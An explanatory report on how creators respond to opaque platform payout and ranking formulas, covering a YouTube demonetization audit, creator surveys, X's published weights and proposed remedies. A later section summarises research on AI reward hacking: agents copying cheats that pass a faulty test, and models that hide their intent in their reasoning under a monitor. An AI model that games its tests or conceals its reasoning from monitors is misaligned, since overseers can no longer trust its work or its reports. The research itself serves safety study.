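TikTok and X don't publish the weights in their payout formulas, and YouTube doesn't say exactly what makes a video unsuitable for ads, so creators have to work out what earns money.

### Dashboards, gossip and paid advice

Creators learn most directly from their own dashboards. YouTube's dashboard shows views and engagement for each video, along with an icon for its advertising status. A yellow dollar sign means YouTube will place few or no ads on the video, which creators call demonetization. The icon doesn't identify the word or scene responsible, so some creators run their own tests. One gave the same video two titles, "gay couple" and "straight couple", and reported that YouTube demonetized it only under the first.

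That result suggests bias, but an inconsistent system could also produce it. Another creator reported that YouTube demonetized a video twice and let it through the third time. If the system flags a borderline video half the time, whatever its title, a quarter of such tests would flag only the "gay couple" version. The creator would have to repeat the test many times to tell bias from inconsistency.

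Creators can learn more by pooling their experience. Bishop (2019), in *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip*, interviewed ten full-time beauty vloggers and treated the theories they exchange as a tool they use in their work. But people mostly post about a demonetized video when they're angry about it, so a forum can fill up with complaints about one subject even if YouTube treats that subject like any other. Copying successful channels can also mislead creators. If 90% of all channels put a shocked face in the thumbnail and it makes no difference, about 90% of the successful ones will do so too.

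Other people sell theories of how YouTube's algorithm works. Bishop (2020) spent three years studying these self-styled experts for *Algorithmic experts*. MacDonald (2023), in *How It Actually Works*, finds that the knowledge in videos offering such advice is "largely speculative", though they still teach creators how to format their work. Urban (2026), in *Learning the algorithm*, analysed 179 videos about the algorithm and found that they present visibility as something a disciplined creator can optimize. On that view, a creator whose video fails should try harder, and the failure is never evidence that the advice was wrong.

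In *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes*, Gallagher and Pecoraro Hernandez (2025) studied 144 Reddit posts by aspiring YouTubers and found that the posters mythologized the algorithm. *Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility*, an ethnography of YouTube creators, reports that some see the algorithm as an omnipotent god. Research reviewed in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) found that some TikTok users believe the algorithm suppresses people because of their social identity.

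These beliefs complicate the natural experiments in earlier sections. If a popular course persuades thousands of people to make longer videos a month before a platform changes its formula, researchers comparing videos from before and after the change may attribute the course's effect to the new formula.

### An audit of YouTube's demonetization

In *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, Dunna, Keith and colleagues checked some of these suspicions from outside YouTube. Until November 2020, YouTube showed ads only on videos that earned money for their creators, so if a video's page contained no ad code, the creator wasn't being paid. From 22 July to 9 September 2020, the researchers checked 354,884 videos from 9,695 channels at least once every two hours. They found the channels through YouTube's Trending page, related channels and links posted in 326 Reddit communities. They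 chose political communities and ones that Reddit had banned or quarantined, so that the sample would include many controversial videos.

Only about 0.5% of the videos lost their ads after publication, but YouTube may have refused to pay for many more. About 13% lacked ads at some point, and most of those never had any during the study. Dunna and colleagues couldn't tell whether YouTube had rejected these videos at upload or their creators had chosen not to run ads.

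Small channels did fare worse than the largest ones. The last column of the table combines the first two results.

| Subscribers | Videos that lost ads | Share of those that regained them | Median hours to reach restored status | Left without ads, per 100,000 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 | 376 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 | 342 |
| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 | 194 |

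A video from a small channel was therefore about twice as likely to end up without ads as one from a channel with over a million subscribers. Nearly half of that gap arose after the first decision. YouTube said at the time that its human reviewers prioritized videos with substantial traffic, so at least some of the difference in waiting time was deliberate.

The gap doesn't prove that YouTube judged the same video differently depending on who posted it. Small channels may have uploaded more material that infringed copyright, or appealed less often. There were too few cases to compare channels of different sizes within one subject. The study lasted only seven weeks, and since small channels waited longer, more of their videos may have regained ads after it ended. The pandemic had also left YouTube short of human reviewers, so the figures may not be typical of a normal year.

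The title words with the highest demonetization rates were "spiderman" (30% of 56 videos), "mobs", "mcgregor", "euphoria" and "conor". Dunna and colleagues suspect copyright claims over films and sporting events in most of these cases. No word led to demonetization every time, so YouTube wasn't relying on a simple list of forbidden title words. Groups of videos about basketball and Islam also had high demonetization rates, and YouTube restored monetization to them at low rates. The basketball videos were mostly NBA game highlights, which again suggests copyright, but the researchers found no clear reason for the decisions on videos about Islam.

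Videos whose captions contained LGBTQ-related words lost ads at almost the average rate, 0.51% against 0.5%. This is limited reassurance because there were only 740 such videos. The rate amounts to about four cases, and a true rate twice as high could easily have produced the same number. The creator with the two titles may also have been describing decisions made at upload, which the audit couldn't detect.

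Some creators believe that YouTube also recommends demonetized videos less. In the week after a video lost its ads, week-over-week growth in its channel's views was about 12 percentage points lower than in the comparison group (95% interval: 1 to 22 points). According to the paper's abstract, demonetization harshly affected smaller channels, but the only statistically significant fall, of 30 points, was among channels with 100,000 to 1 million subscribers. Channels with fewer than 100,000 had an estimated rise of 16 points, which could be due to chance. The audit doesn't establish whether YouTube recommends demonetized videos less, because a channel whose clip of a fight has just gone viral will probably lose views the following week with or without ads.

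### What demonetized creators said and did

For *I'm not sure what difference is between their content and mine*, Ma and Kou (2022) interviewed 21 YouTubers in early 2021 whose channels had between about 2,000 and 497,000 subscribers. The YouTubers judged whether YouTube was fair by comparing themselves with other creators, checking whether its decisions were consistent with its policies, and asking whether they had any say. Ma and Kou recruited some of them by searching Twitter for words such as "demonetization", so the sample can't show how common their experiences were.

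One participant, a Black woman with a small fitness channel, noticed that women with over a million subscribers never complained of demonetization in their videos. She inferred that it wasn't happening to them and wondered whether race played a part. The audit supports her suspicion about channel size, but its rates are too low to explain how often she said she was demonetized. At those rates, a small channel would expect to lose ads on about one video in 200, and a very large channel on about one in 300. Either her videos were demonetized at upload, or her channel differed in some other way.

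Size also affected whom creators could ask for help. YouTube usually assigns a partner manager to channels with over 100,000 subscribers, and one small creator described asking larger ones to pass questions on to their managers. This may be one reason larger channels regained their ads more often.

Dunna and colleagues also summarize earlier work by Caplan and Gillespie, who studied 90 videos in which creators described their problems with demonetization, and interviewed several YouTube partners. YouTube applies different policies to established media companies and amateurs, which Caplan and Gillespie call "tiered governance". For example, creators complained that YouTube had demonetized YouTuber Casey Neistat's video about the 2017 Las Vegas shooting while ads ran on Jimmy Kimmel's television monologue about the same event. Neistat himself said that Kimmel's network had a contract allowing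 it to sell its own ads, so a difference in contracts can look like a biased algorithm.

The clearest case of self-censorship in Ma and Kou's interviews comes from a creator of educational videos, who said that YouTube demonetized her community's videos about COVID-19 in about May to July 2020. Creators there kept telling people to take care but stopped naming the disease. YouTube later allowed such videos to carry normal ads. In the audit, which began in late July, videos with pandemic-related words in their captions lost ads slightly less often than average. Naming the disease may have put ads at risk in May but no longer did by August, and creators who still avoided the name would not have found out.

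*How advertiser-friendly is my video?* (Ma and Kou, 2021) analysed 3,086 discussion threads from Reddit's YouTube forum. Creators described changing titles and thumbnails until the ads came back, asking fans for money on Patreon, and trying other video sites. One uploaded each video two or three days before its release to leave time for an appeal. This makes sense because a successful appeal doesn't recover lost income. If a video gets 70% of its views in the first two days and the review takes two days, a mistake costs the creator 70% of the ad revenue even though YouTube corrects it.

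Some tactics make the video worse for viewers, whether or not they help the creator. In *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026), YouTubers describe making reused footage semi-transparent or lowering its resolution because they believed this might affect automated detection, though they didn't know whether it worked.

Interviews can uncover reasons that upload counts can't show. The study of YouTube's 2018 entry threshold could estimate how much less creators posted, but not whether they missed the income or the status. But people don't always know why they changed, and a creator may blame the algorithm when a series fails because it is dull. Interviews also can't show how many videos a payout rule added or removed, because they don't record what the same people would have made under another rule.

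### Surveys of income and stress

Surveys reach more people, but most recent ones come from companies with something to sell.

| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Respondents | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Create, 2025 | Patreon | 1,000 US creators | 78% say algorithms affect what they make; 70% have unpredictable monthly income |
| Creator Mental Health Study, 2025 | Creators 4 Mental Health, sponsored by Opus, BeReal, Social Currant, Statusphere and the AAKOMA Project | Over 500 North American creators | 62% report burnout; 69% report financial insecurity |
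| The State of Creators, 2026 | CreatorIQ, an influencer-marketing company, with Influencers.club | 5,095 creators in 100 countries | 67% earned less than $10,000 a year |
| Creator Marketing Report, 2026 | The Digital Dept., an influencer-marketing agency | Its own creators | 51.7% call unpredictable algorithms their biggest challenge |

Patreon earns money when creators rely less on advertising platforms, and its *State of Create in 2025* says the company commissioned the research after seeing those platforms bury creators' posts. According to Net Influencer's *Patreon 2025 State of Create report*, 75% of creators also said that platforms punish people who don't publish constantly. The survey didn't test whether this is true, but the belief could lead creators to publish filler even if it is false. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it counts a creator who changes a thumbnail the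 same as one who abandons a subject.

Net Influencer reports The Digital Dept.'s figures as 51.7% for algorithms and 13.8% each for brand budgets and crowded markets. Counts of 15, 4 and 4 people out of 29 would produce those percentages, so the sample could have been that small, though it may have been larger.

When CreatorIQ asked creators about barriers to growth in July 2025, 18% named algorithm changes and 17% named a lack of consistent brand deals, according to EMARKETER's *For creators, the biggest threat to business growth isn't burnout*. In the 2026 survey, reported in CreatorIQ's *The State of Creators*, the lack of consistent brand deals ranked first. This fits the earlier evidence that sponsors matter more than platform payouts to most creators' income, but it doesn't show that algorithms became less of a worry, because a one-point lead could easily reverse by chance.

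The mental health study comes closest to linking stress with platform changes. According to Net Influencer, creators told the study's interviewers that their reach and income had fallen suddenly and without explanation, and one described views dropping by 80% in a day. Creators 4 Mental Health also reports that one in ten creators had suicidal thoughts, nearly twice the rate among US adults. Creators are probably younger than the average adult, and younger people report such thoughts more often, so a fair comparison would match people by age. TheWrap's *Creators Are Nearly Twice as Likely to Experience Suicidal Thoughts* reports that burnout was highest among those who had been creators for at least five years. This may be because long careers wear people down, or because veterans depend more on the income.

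These surveys ask about algorithms and income in general. They don't follow the same creators through a particular payout change, so they can't show how many changed their format, length, subject or schedule in response. A researcher could study this more directly with YouTube's new Shorts floor, by asking creators in January 2027 what they plan to change and comparing their answers with what they upload after February.

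### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

Keeping the reward criteria secret may redirect creators' wasted effort more than it reduces it. The usual argument for secrecy is that people can't target a number they don't know, and the clustering of YouTube videos just past ten minutes shows how precisely they target one they do know.

In the earlier example, ads are worth $40 to any video that reaches ten minutes, and padding costs $10 times the square of the minutes added. Suppose creators' natural video lengths are spread evenly between 8 and 14 minutes. If the platform publishes the rule, the third of creators who fall short pad their videos by an average of one minute, or 20 seconds averaged across all creators. If creators know only that the threshold is somewhere between 8 and 14 minutes, each extra minute seems to raise their chance of qualifying by a sixth, which is worth $6.67.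 Their most profitable choice is then to add 20 seconds, and nearly all of them do, including those whose videos were already long enough.

Total padding is therefore about the same. Secrecy still has an advantage, because viewers will hardly notice 20 seconds of padding, while two minutes would annoy them. That advantage disappears if a popular course convinces everyone that the threshold is 12 minutes. Creators whose videos run between 10 and 12 minutes will then pad them unnecessarily.

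The interviews support the claim that hidden rules produce superstition and self-censorship, and they show that secrecy doesn't stop people from trying to get around a rule. They can't show whether creators would game the system more if YouTube published all its rules, because no study compares hidden and published versions of the same rule. Creators still have to guess when a rule is published. Amazon told authors it would pay by the page, and they still drew opposite conclusions about whether to write short or long books.

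A platform has the best reason to publish a rule when obeying it is useful in itself. X wants creators to label AI-generated war footage, so it should hope for exact compliance, but nobody benefits when a creator exactly meets a minimum length. It is harder to judge whether platforms should explain individual decisions. Ma and Kou suggest that YouTube should tell a creator when the thumbnail was the problem, which would spare honest people days of guessing. The same message would also help someone who reposts stolen clips find the smallest edit that gets them through review.

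Platforms could also publish how often they demonetize videos, and how often they reverse those decisions, by subject and channel size. Those figures would let the fitness creator check her suspicion without revealing how to evade the system. Outsiders can no longer collect them as Dunna and colleagues did, because in November 2020 YouTube began showing ads on videos that earn their creators nothing.

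## What carries over to the objectives of AI recommenders

Outsiders can no longer see which YouTube videos lose their ads, but X has published much of the formula it uses to rank posts. Ranking objectives reward creators with reach, so the evidence on payout formulas applies directly to how those objectives should be written. It also applies, more loosely, to AI systems trained to earn a reward, which behave like creators in some ways but not others.

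### A weighted sum of predictions

X's recommender estimates how likely a particular viewer is to reply to a post, like it, repost it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of action *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) points out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each action is worth.

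Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Its 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Social Media Today also lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with.

X has since rebuilt the part that makes the predictions. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that replaced hundreds of hand-designed features. X kept the weighted sum but changed the weights. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the weights X released in August 2026 cut the value of a reply to 5, left the values of likes and reposts unchanged, and assigned 20 to sharing a post by copying its link.

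The new reply weight alone can reverse the order of two posts. The predictions in this example are invented.

| | Argument about parking | Photo of a restored tram |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of a repost | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a like | 5% | 40% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.575 | 0.385 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.235 | 0.300 |

The order flips at a reply weight of about 7.2. The viewer and the posts haven't changed, but someone who posts for reach now has a reason to photograph trams. Such reversals may be uncommon across a whole feed. When Li and Gao applied the 2026 weights in a simulation of X, the ranking of posts hardly changed (a correlation of 0.995 with the old order).

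X makes several adjustments after the sum. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, explains that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If the viewer and author follow each other, the reply weight on an original post rises from 5 to 20. The argument would therefore outscore the photo again between mutual followers, by 0.835 to 0.45.

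Each weight multiplies the probability of an action, so the weights alone don't show how much each action affects a post's score. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, which some users misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. X says the average chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like. With a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

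The weights also keep changing, so a creator who learned them in August would be out of date by December. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the December code, Mick counts four increases since August in the penalty for a predicted "not interested", from 43.2 to 55.72.

### Creators and trained models

A ranker like X's learns to predict users' actions accurately, and a formula then uses those predictions to score posts and pick the highest. This gives the ranker little scope to game the formula, so most of the gaming comes from creators. A recommender trained by trial and error to increase viewing over several weeks would have more scope, because it could earn reward by showing people things that make them likely to watch more later. Language models trained on rewards are the best-studied optimizers of this kind.

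Like creators, they find cheap ways to raise the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large model stand in for human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimized a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. When the system wrote many answers and kept the one the imitation liked best, the stand-in's score followed

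*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the imitation's errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and is back to zero when *d* reaches 5.

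Creators produce the same result in the earlier example of quality and bait. As bait becomes easier to make, the measure rises but the value to viewers falls. A platform that stops checking after the first good results could miss the decline in either case.

Successful tricks also spread. Creators learn them from forums and paid courses, and AI agents can learn them from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Vaid told them not to cheat, and they could instead submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. The share that cheated was 7% among agents working alone, 4% among those who saw only honest work from teammates, and 94% among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

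Rejecting cheats helped less than one might hope. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one, nearly always labelled as rejected. They could still see that the rejected code passed the test. A platform that punishes a trick in public may have the same problem, since it also reveals the trick. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

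Vaid's results also bear on whether to publish a rule. With an empty record of past work, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. But the setting encouraged cheating unusually strongly, because no honest code could pass Vaid's faulty test, whereas an honest creator can usually earn something. The agents also weren't being trained during the experiments. They copied what they saw, which is closer to creators exchanging tips than to a model learning from a reward.

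Penalizing one trick can lead people to switch to another, as when Meta's penalties for stolen pictures gave page owners a reason to generate new ones. Vaid cites a similar result from AI training. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers added the monitor to the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. YouTubers who blur reused footage to escape detection are responding to a similar incentive. In both cases, a count of detected offences would overstate how well the penalty worked.

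The comparison between creators and trained models is limited because creators have motives of their own, such as love of a subject or income from sponsors. Children's channels on YouTube cut output by only 18% after ad prices apparently fell by almost three-quarters. Models also bring existing tendencies to a task. In all 84 cases where Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a cheat that a faulty test had accepted, the model reported the test. Other models given the same task usually copied the cheat. But Claude's restraint comes from earlier training, and further training on a bad reward could weaken it.

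Creators can also leave, and much of the harm from a badly designed payout may come from careful creators giving up. Nothing equivalent happens in a training run. Creators take weeks or months to film something new and see how it does, while a model in training can attempt the same problem thousands of times in a day. We should therefore expect a model to find a loophole sooner than creators would, so the slow responses in the payout studies are a poor guide to how long a designer has to react.

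Creators can also object, and X dropped its plan to favour local audiences after users complained. A model can flag a faulty test only if someone has given it a way to do so and reads the reports. But engineers can restart training from the same saved copy with a different reward and compare the results, while nobody can rerun 2018 with Facebook's old formula.

### Asking viewers what they value

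Every remedy for a flawed engagement measure needs some other evidence of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* why behaviour alone may not be enough, even for a platform that cares only about its users. They model a person as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The impulsive side may keep watching when the deliberate side would rather stop, and the platform sees only that the person kept watching.

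In a simplified case, someone opens an app for one video they want. After each video, they start another without thinking with probability *m*, so they watch 1/(1 − *m*) videos on average. That is two videos when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If only the first video was worth their time, raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases engagement fivefold without adding any value. More engagement can also mean better videos, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether value rises with engagement depends on how the platform's content changes. Someone who knows they have this habit may deliberately avoid the app altogether.

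Surveys can measure viewers' deliberate judgments. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the viewing as valued only if they give it four or five. This would identify a tedious tutorial that people sat through to get the answer. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected public evidence from platforms and found that adding surveys about individual items can increase retention more than ranking by engagement alone.

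Few viewers answer surveys. If one view in a thousand produces a rating, a video with 10,000 views gets ten. With a typical spread of 1.2 stars, the standard error of its average is about 0.4 stars, so the platform couldn't reliably tell a 4.0 video from a 3.6. To fill the gap, YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. But the predictions have to rely on other data, including behaviour, so creators may be able to raise a predicted rating without pleasing anyone. Surveys also record what viewers believe at the time, so people who took the fake animal rescue for a real one would probably have given it five stars.

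Another option is to ask people about their values in general and rank posts to match. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the study behind *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, in which 715 X users answered questions about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers also built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values its user states. Ziv Epstein, the first author, warns that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. Milli and colleagues' audit found a version of this problem in the feed they built from stated preferences, which mainly removed tweets from the other political side.

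People may also describe the person they would like to be. Someone who says they value learning may still want a comedy on Friday night, and a feed of lectures would serve them badly. One way round this is to let people adjust the feed as they use it. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky inspect and change their own feed. Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use such controls, but that when they do, their choices agree well with surveys and other signs of quality. The controls are therefore a useful source of data even if most feeds still run on defaults.

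### Waiting to see who comes back

A platform can use long-term retention as an objective without asking viewers to do anything extra. It rewards its recommender when people are still using the service months later, on the theory that they won't keep returning to something that wastes their time. A misleading thumbnail gets a click today but may keep the viewer from returning next month.

In practice, retention is hard to attribute to individual videos. Suppose 80% of viewers return the following month and one video raises that share by 0.01 percentage points. A standard experiment would need about 250 million viewers in each group to detect the effect. Platforms can use retention to choose between whole ranking rules, but they need a faster proxy to choose between videos, and creators will respond to that proxy.

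Retention also fails to separate value from habit. A person who returns every evening and regrets it counts as a success. Cunningham and colleagues see strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, so a platform that began judging its ranking formula by retention might keep much of that formula. Creators who knew that repeat visits mattered would have a reason to end each episode on a cliffhanger, which YouTube's use of watch time already encouraged.

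### Agreement, caps and gates

A platform can also keep using engagement signals but combine them differently, for example by favouring posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group like an attack on a politician, while 45% of each like a report on flood repairs. Ranking by the average puts the attack first, at 50% to 45%. If the platform ranks by the lower of the two figures instead, the report comes first, at 45% to 10%, so a creator can't make up for low approval in one group with high approval in the other.

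Community Notes shows a correction only when users who usually disagree rate it helpful, and Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that engagement from a diverse set of users is a good sign of quality. But agreement is an imperfect sign of accuracy. Most submitted notes never appear, and some of those are presumably accurate notes on subjects where the sides won't agree. A ranking based on agreement would also favour pleasant pictures over an important investigation that half the audience dislikes. It would require sorting users into groups, which gives people a reason to run accounts that pose as the other side.

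Caps limit how much any one signal can contribute to a post's score. If predicted replies can add no more than 0.25 under the 2023 weights, the argument about parking falls from 0.575 to 0.285, while the tram photo stays at 0.385. Provoking replies then stops raising the argument's score before it overtakes the widely liked photo. Using several capped measures should make gaming harder, since a creator needs a different trick for each.

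The closest thing to a cap in X's published code is a discount on repeated posts by the same author. According to JOPR, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. This stops one account from filling a feed, but someone who runs twenty accounts avoids the discount. Creators can also treat a cap as a target, as book stuffers did with Amazon's page limit. No published experiment seems to have isolated how creators respond to caps in a ranking formula, so the case for such caps is mostly theoretical.

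Li and Gao argue for a gate, a condition that a post must meet before other signals count in full. They start from the fact that in any weighted sum, enough of one action can replace any other. At the 2023 weights, 27 percentage points of predicted likes count as much as one point of predicted replies. In 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, they found that posts linking to unreliable sites got fewer replies than posts linking to reliable sites with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the combined total of replies, reposts and quotes on the unreliable posts, and 46% on the reliable ones.

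Their gate therefore shrinks a post's whole score if the model predicts few replies and quotes. In the simulation, this reduced the share of exposure going to unreliable sources by up to about 8%. Changing the weights was much less effective. Of the 2,083 combinations of weights they tried, 74% worsened the gap between unreliable and reliable sources, and the few that helped most changed the feed so much that a platform would be unlikely to adopt them.

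The simulation holds users and creators fixed, which matters a great deal when the gate depends on replies. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful because they take effort to write. But X's first payout formula, which depended on ads among the replies, gave creators a reason to start arguments. The parking post would pass this gate more easily than the tram photo. A publisher of false stories could probably pass it too by ending each post with an insulting question.

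Gates based on a post's form encourage padding, as YouTube's ten-minute rule did. According to Hello AI, X's code also has such a gate, which gives a predicted video view no weight if the video is shorter than a minimum length.

### Learned judges

A model that reads the post can, in principle, assess what the platform cares about. X's originality program depends on such judgments, and its ranking code now includes them too. Mick reports that X's language model, Grok, labels posts that push people to reply, and that, according to X, predicted replies don't count for those posts. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is live. Under this rule, the parking argument's score would drop from 0.235 to 0.035 if Grok labelled it as fishing for replies.

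*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that such judgments can affect people. In an experiment with 1,256 X users, a language model identified posts expressing hostility towards political opponents, and a browser extension moved them up or down the feed. After about ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The people who wrote the posts didn't know about the experiment, so it can't show how they would write if the model's judgments determined how many people saw their posts.

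A creator with a text generator can do what Gao and colleagues' system did, generating many drafts and keeping the one a judge scores highest, so their results suggest what might happen next. Suppose the judge's score is a post's true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of one. Someone who generates 100 drafts and posts the highest-scoring one can expect it to score about 3.5 above average, half from quality and half from luck. The judge overrates that post, but readers still get one of above-average quality. The outcome is worse if the error isn't random. If the judge favors confident openings and long lists of sources, the creator can easily supply more of those, and the quality of the chosen post may fall.

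Outsiders also find it hard to check a learned judge. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of X's recommender back from the feed and found 13 places where the code depends on something X hadn't released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and adding Grok made this worse because X didn't release Grok's instructions or weights. X published much more in August 2026, after the audited version. Even so, a creator whom Grok has labelled a reply-fisher can't check that decision the way anyone can recompute a weighted sum from its inputs.

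A platform could reduce these problems by keeping a second judge that never affects ranking or pay, ideally a panel of people who rate a random sample of posts. If the ranking judge's scores rise and the panel's don't, creators are probably learning to raise the ranking judge's scores without improving their posts. The panel would be slow and expensive, but it could be small, since it only has to estimate the overall quality of the catalogue, not score every post.

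### The case for counting clicks

All of these remedies take more work than counting what people do, and some replace a measurable bias with one that is harder to detect. Platforms collect engagement data automatically with every view, even for a new video by someone with forty subscribers, who might wait a year for a single survey response. The data arrive within seconds, so a platform can catch its mistakes quickly.

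Engagement is also fairly resistant to the opinions of whoever runs the platform. Staff who dislike a political movement, or monkey comedy, can without noticing write a quality standard that excludes it. A count of minutes watched is much harder to bias this way. Choosing the weights still involves judgment, but a published list of weights is short enough for critics to argue about. People whose tastes the educated staff of a technology company don't share may be able to influence recommendations only through their clicks.

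Engagement does track demand, though imperfectly. Users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, even though they disliked its choice of political tweets. YouTube made misleading videos less rewarding by switching from clicks to watch time, a better engagement measure that didn't require a survey or a judge. Narayanan praised Twitter's 2023 formula for leaving out a worse measure, how long people pause over a post, because people can't help staring at things they would never choose to share. X's 2026 weights, however, include a small amount for each second of that pause.

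This case is most convincing when the catalogue is mostly fixed and viewers can judge what they are getting. A music service that recommends old albums could do well with little more than a record of which ones people finish and replay. The case is weaker where new material costs almost nothing to make, because the measure then affects what people produce as well as what the platform selects. In those markets, a monthly survey of even a few thousand viewers, kept separate from ranking and pay, would show whether the engagement numbers still mean what they used to.
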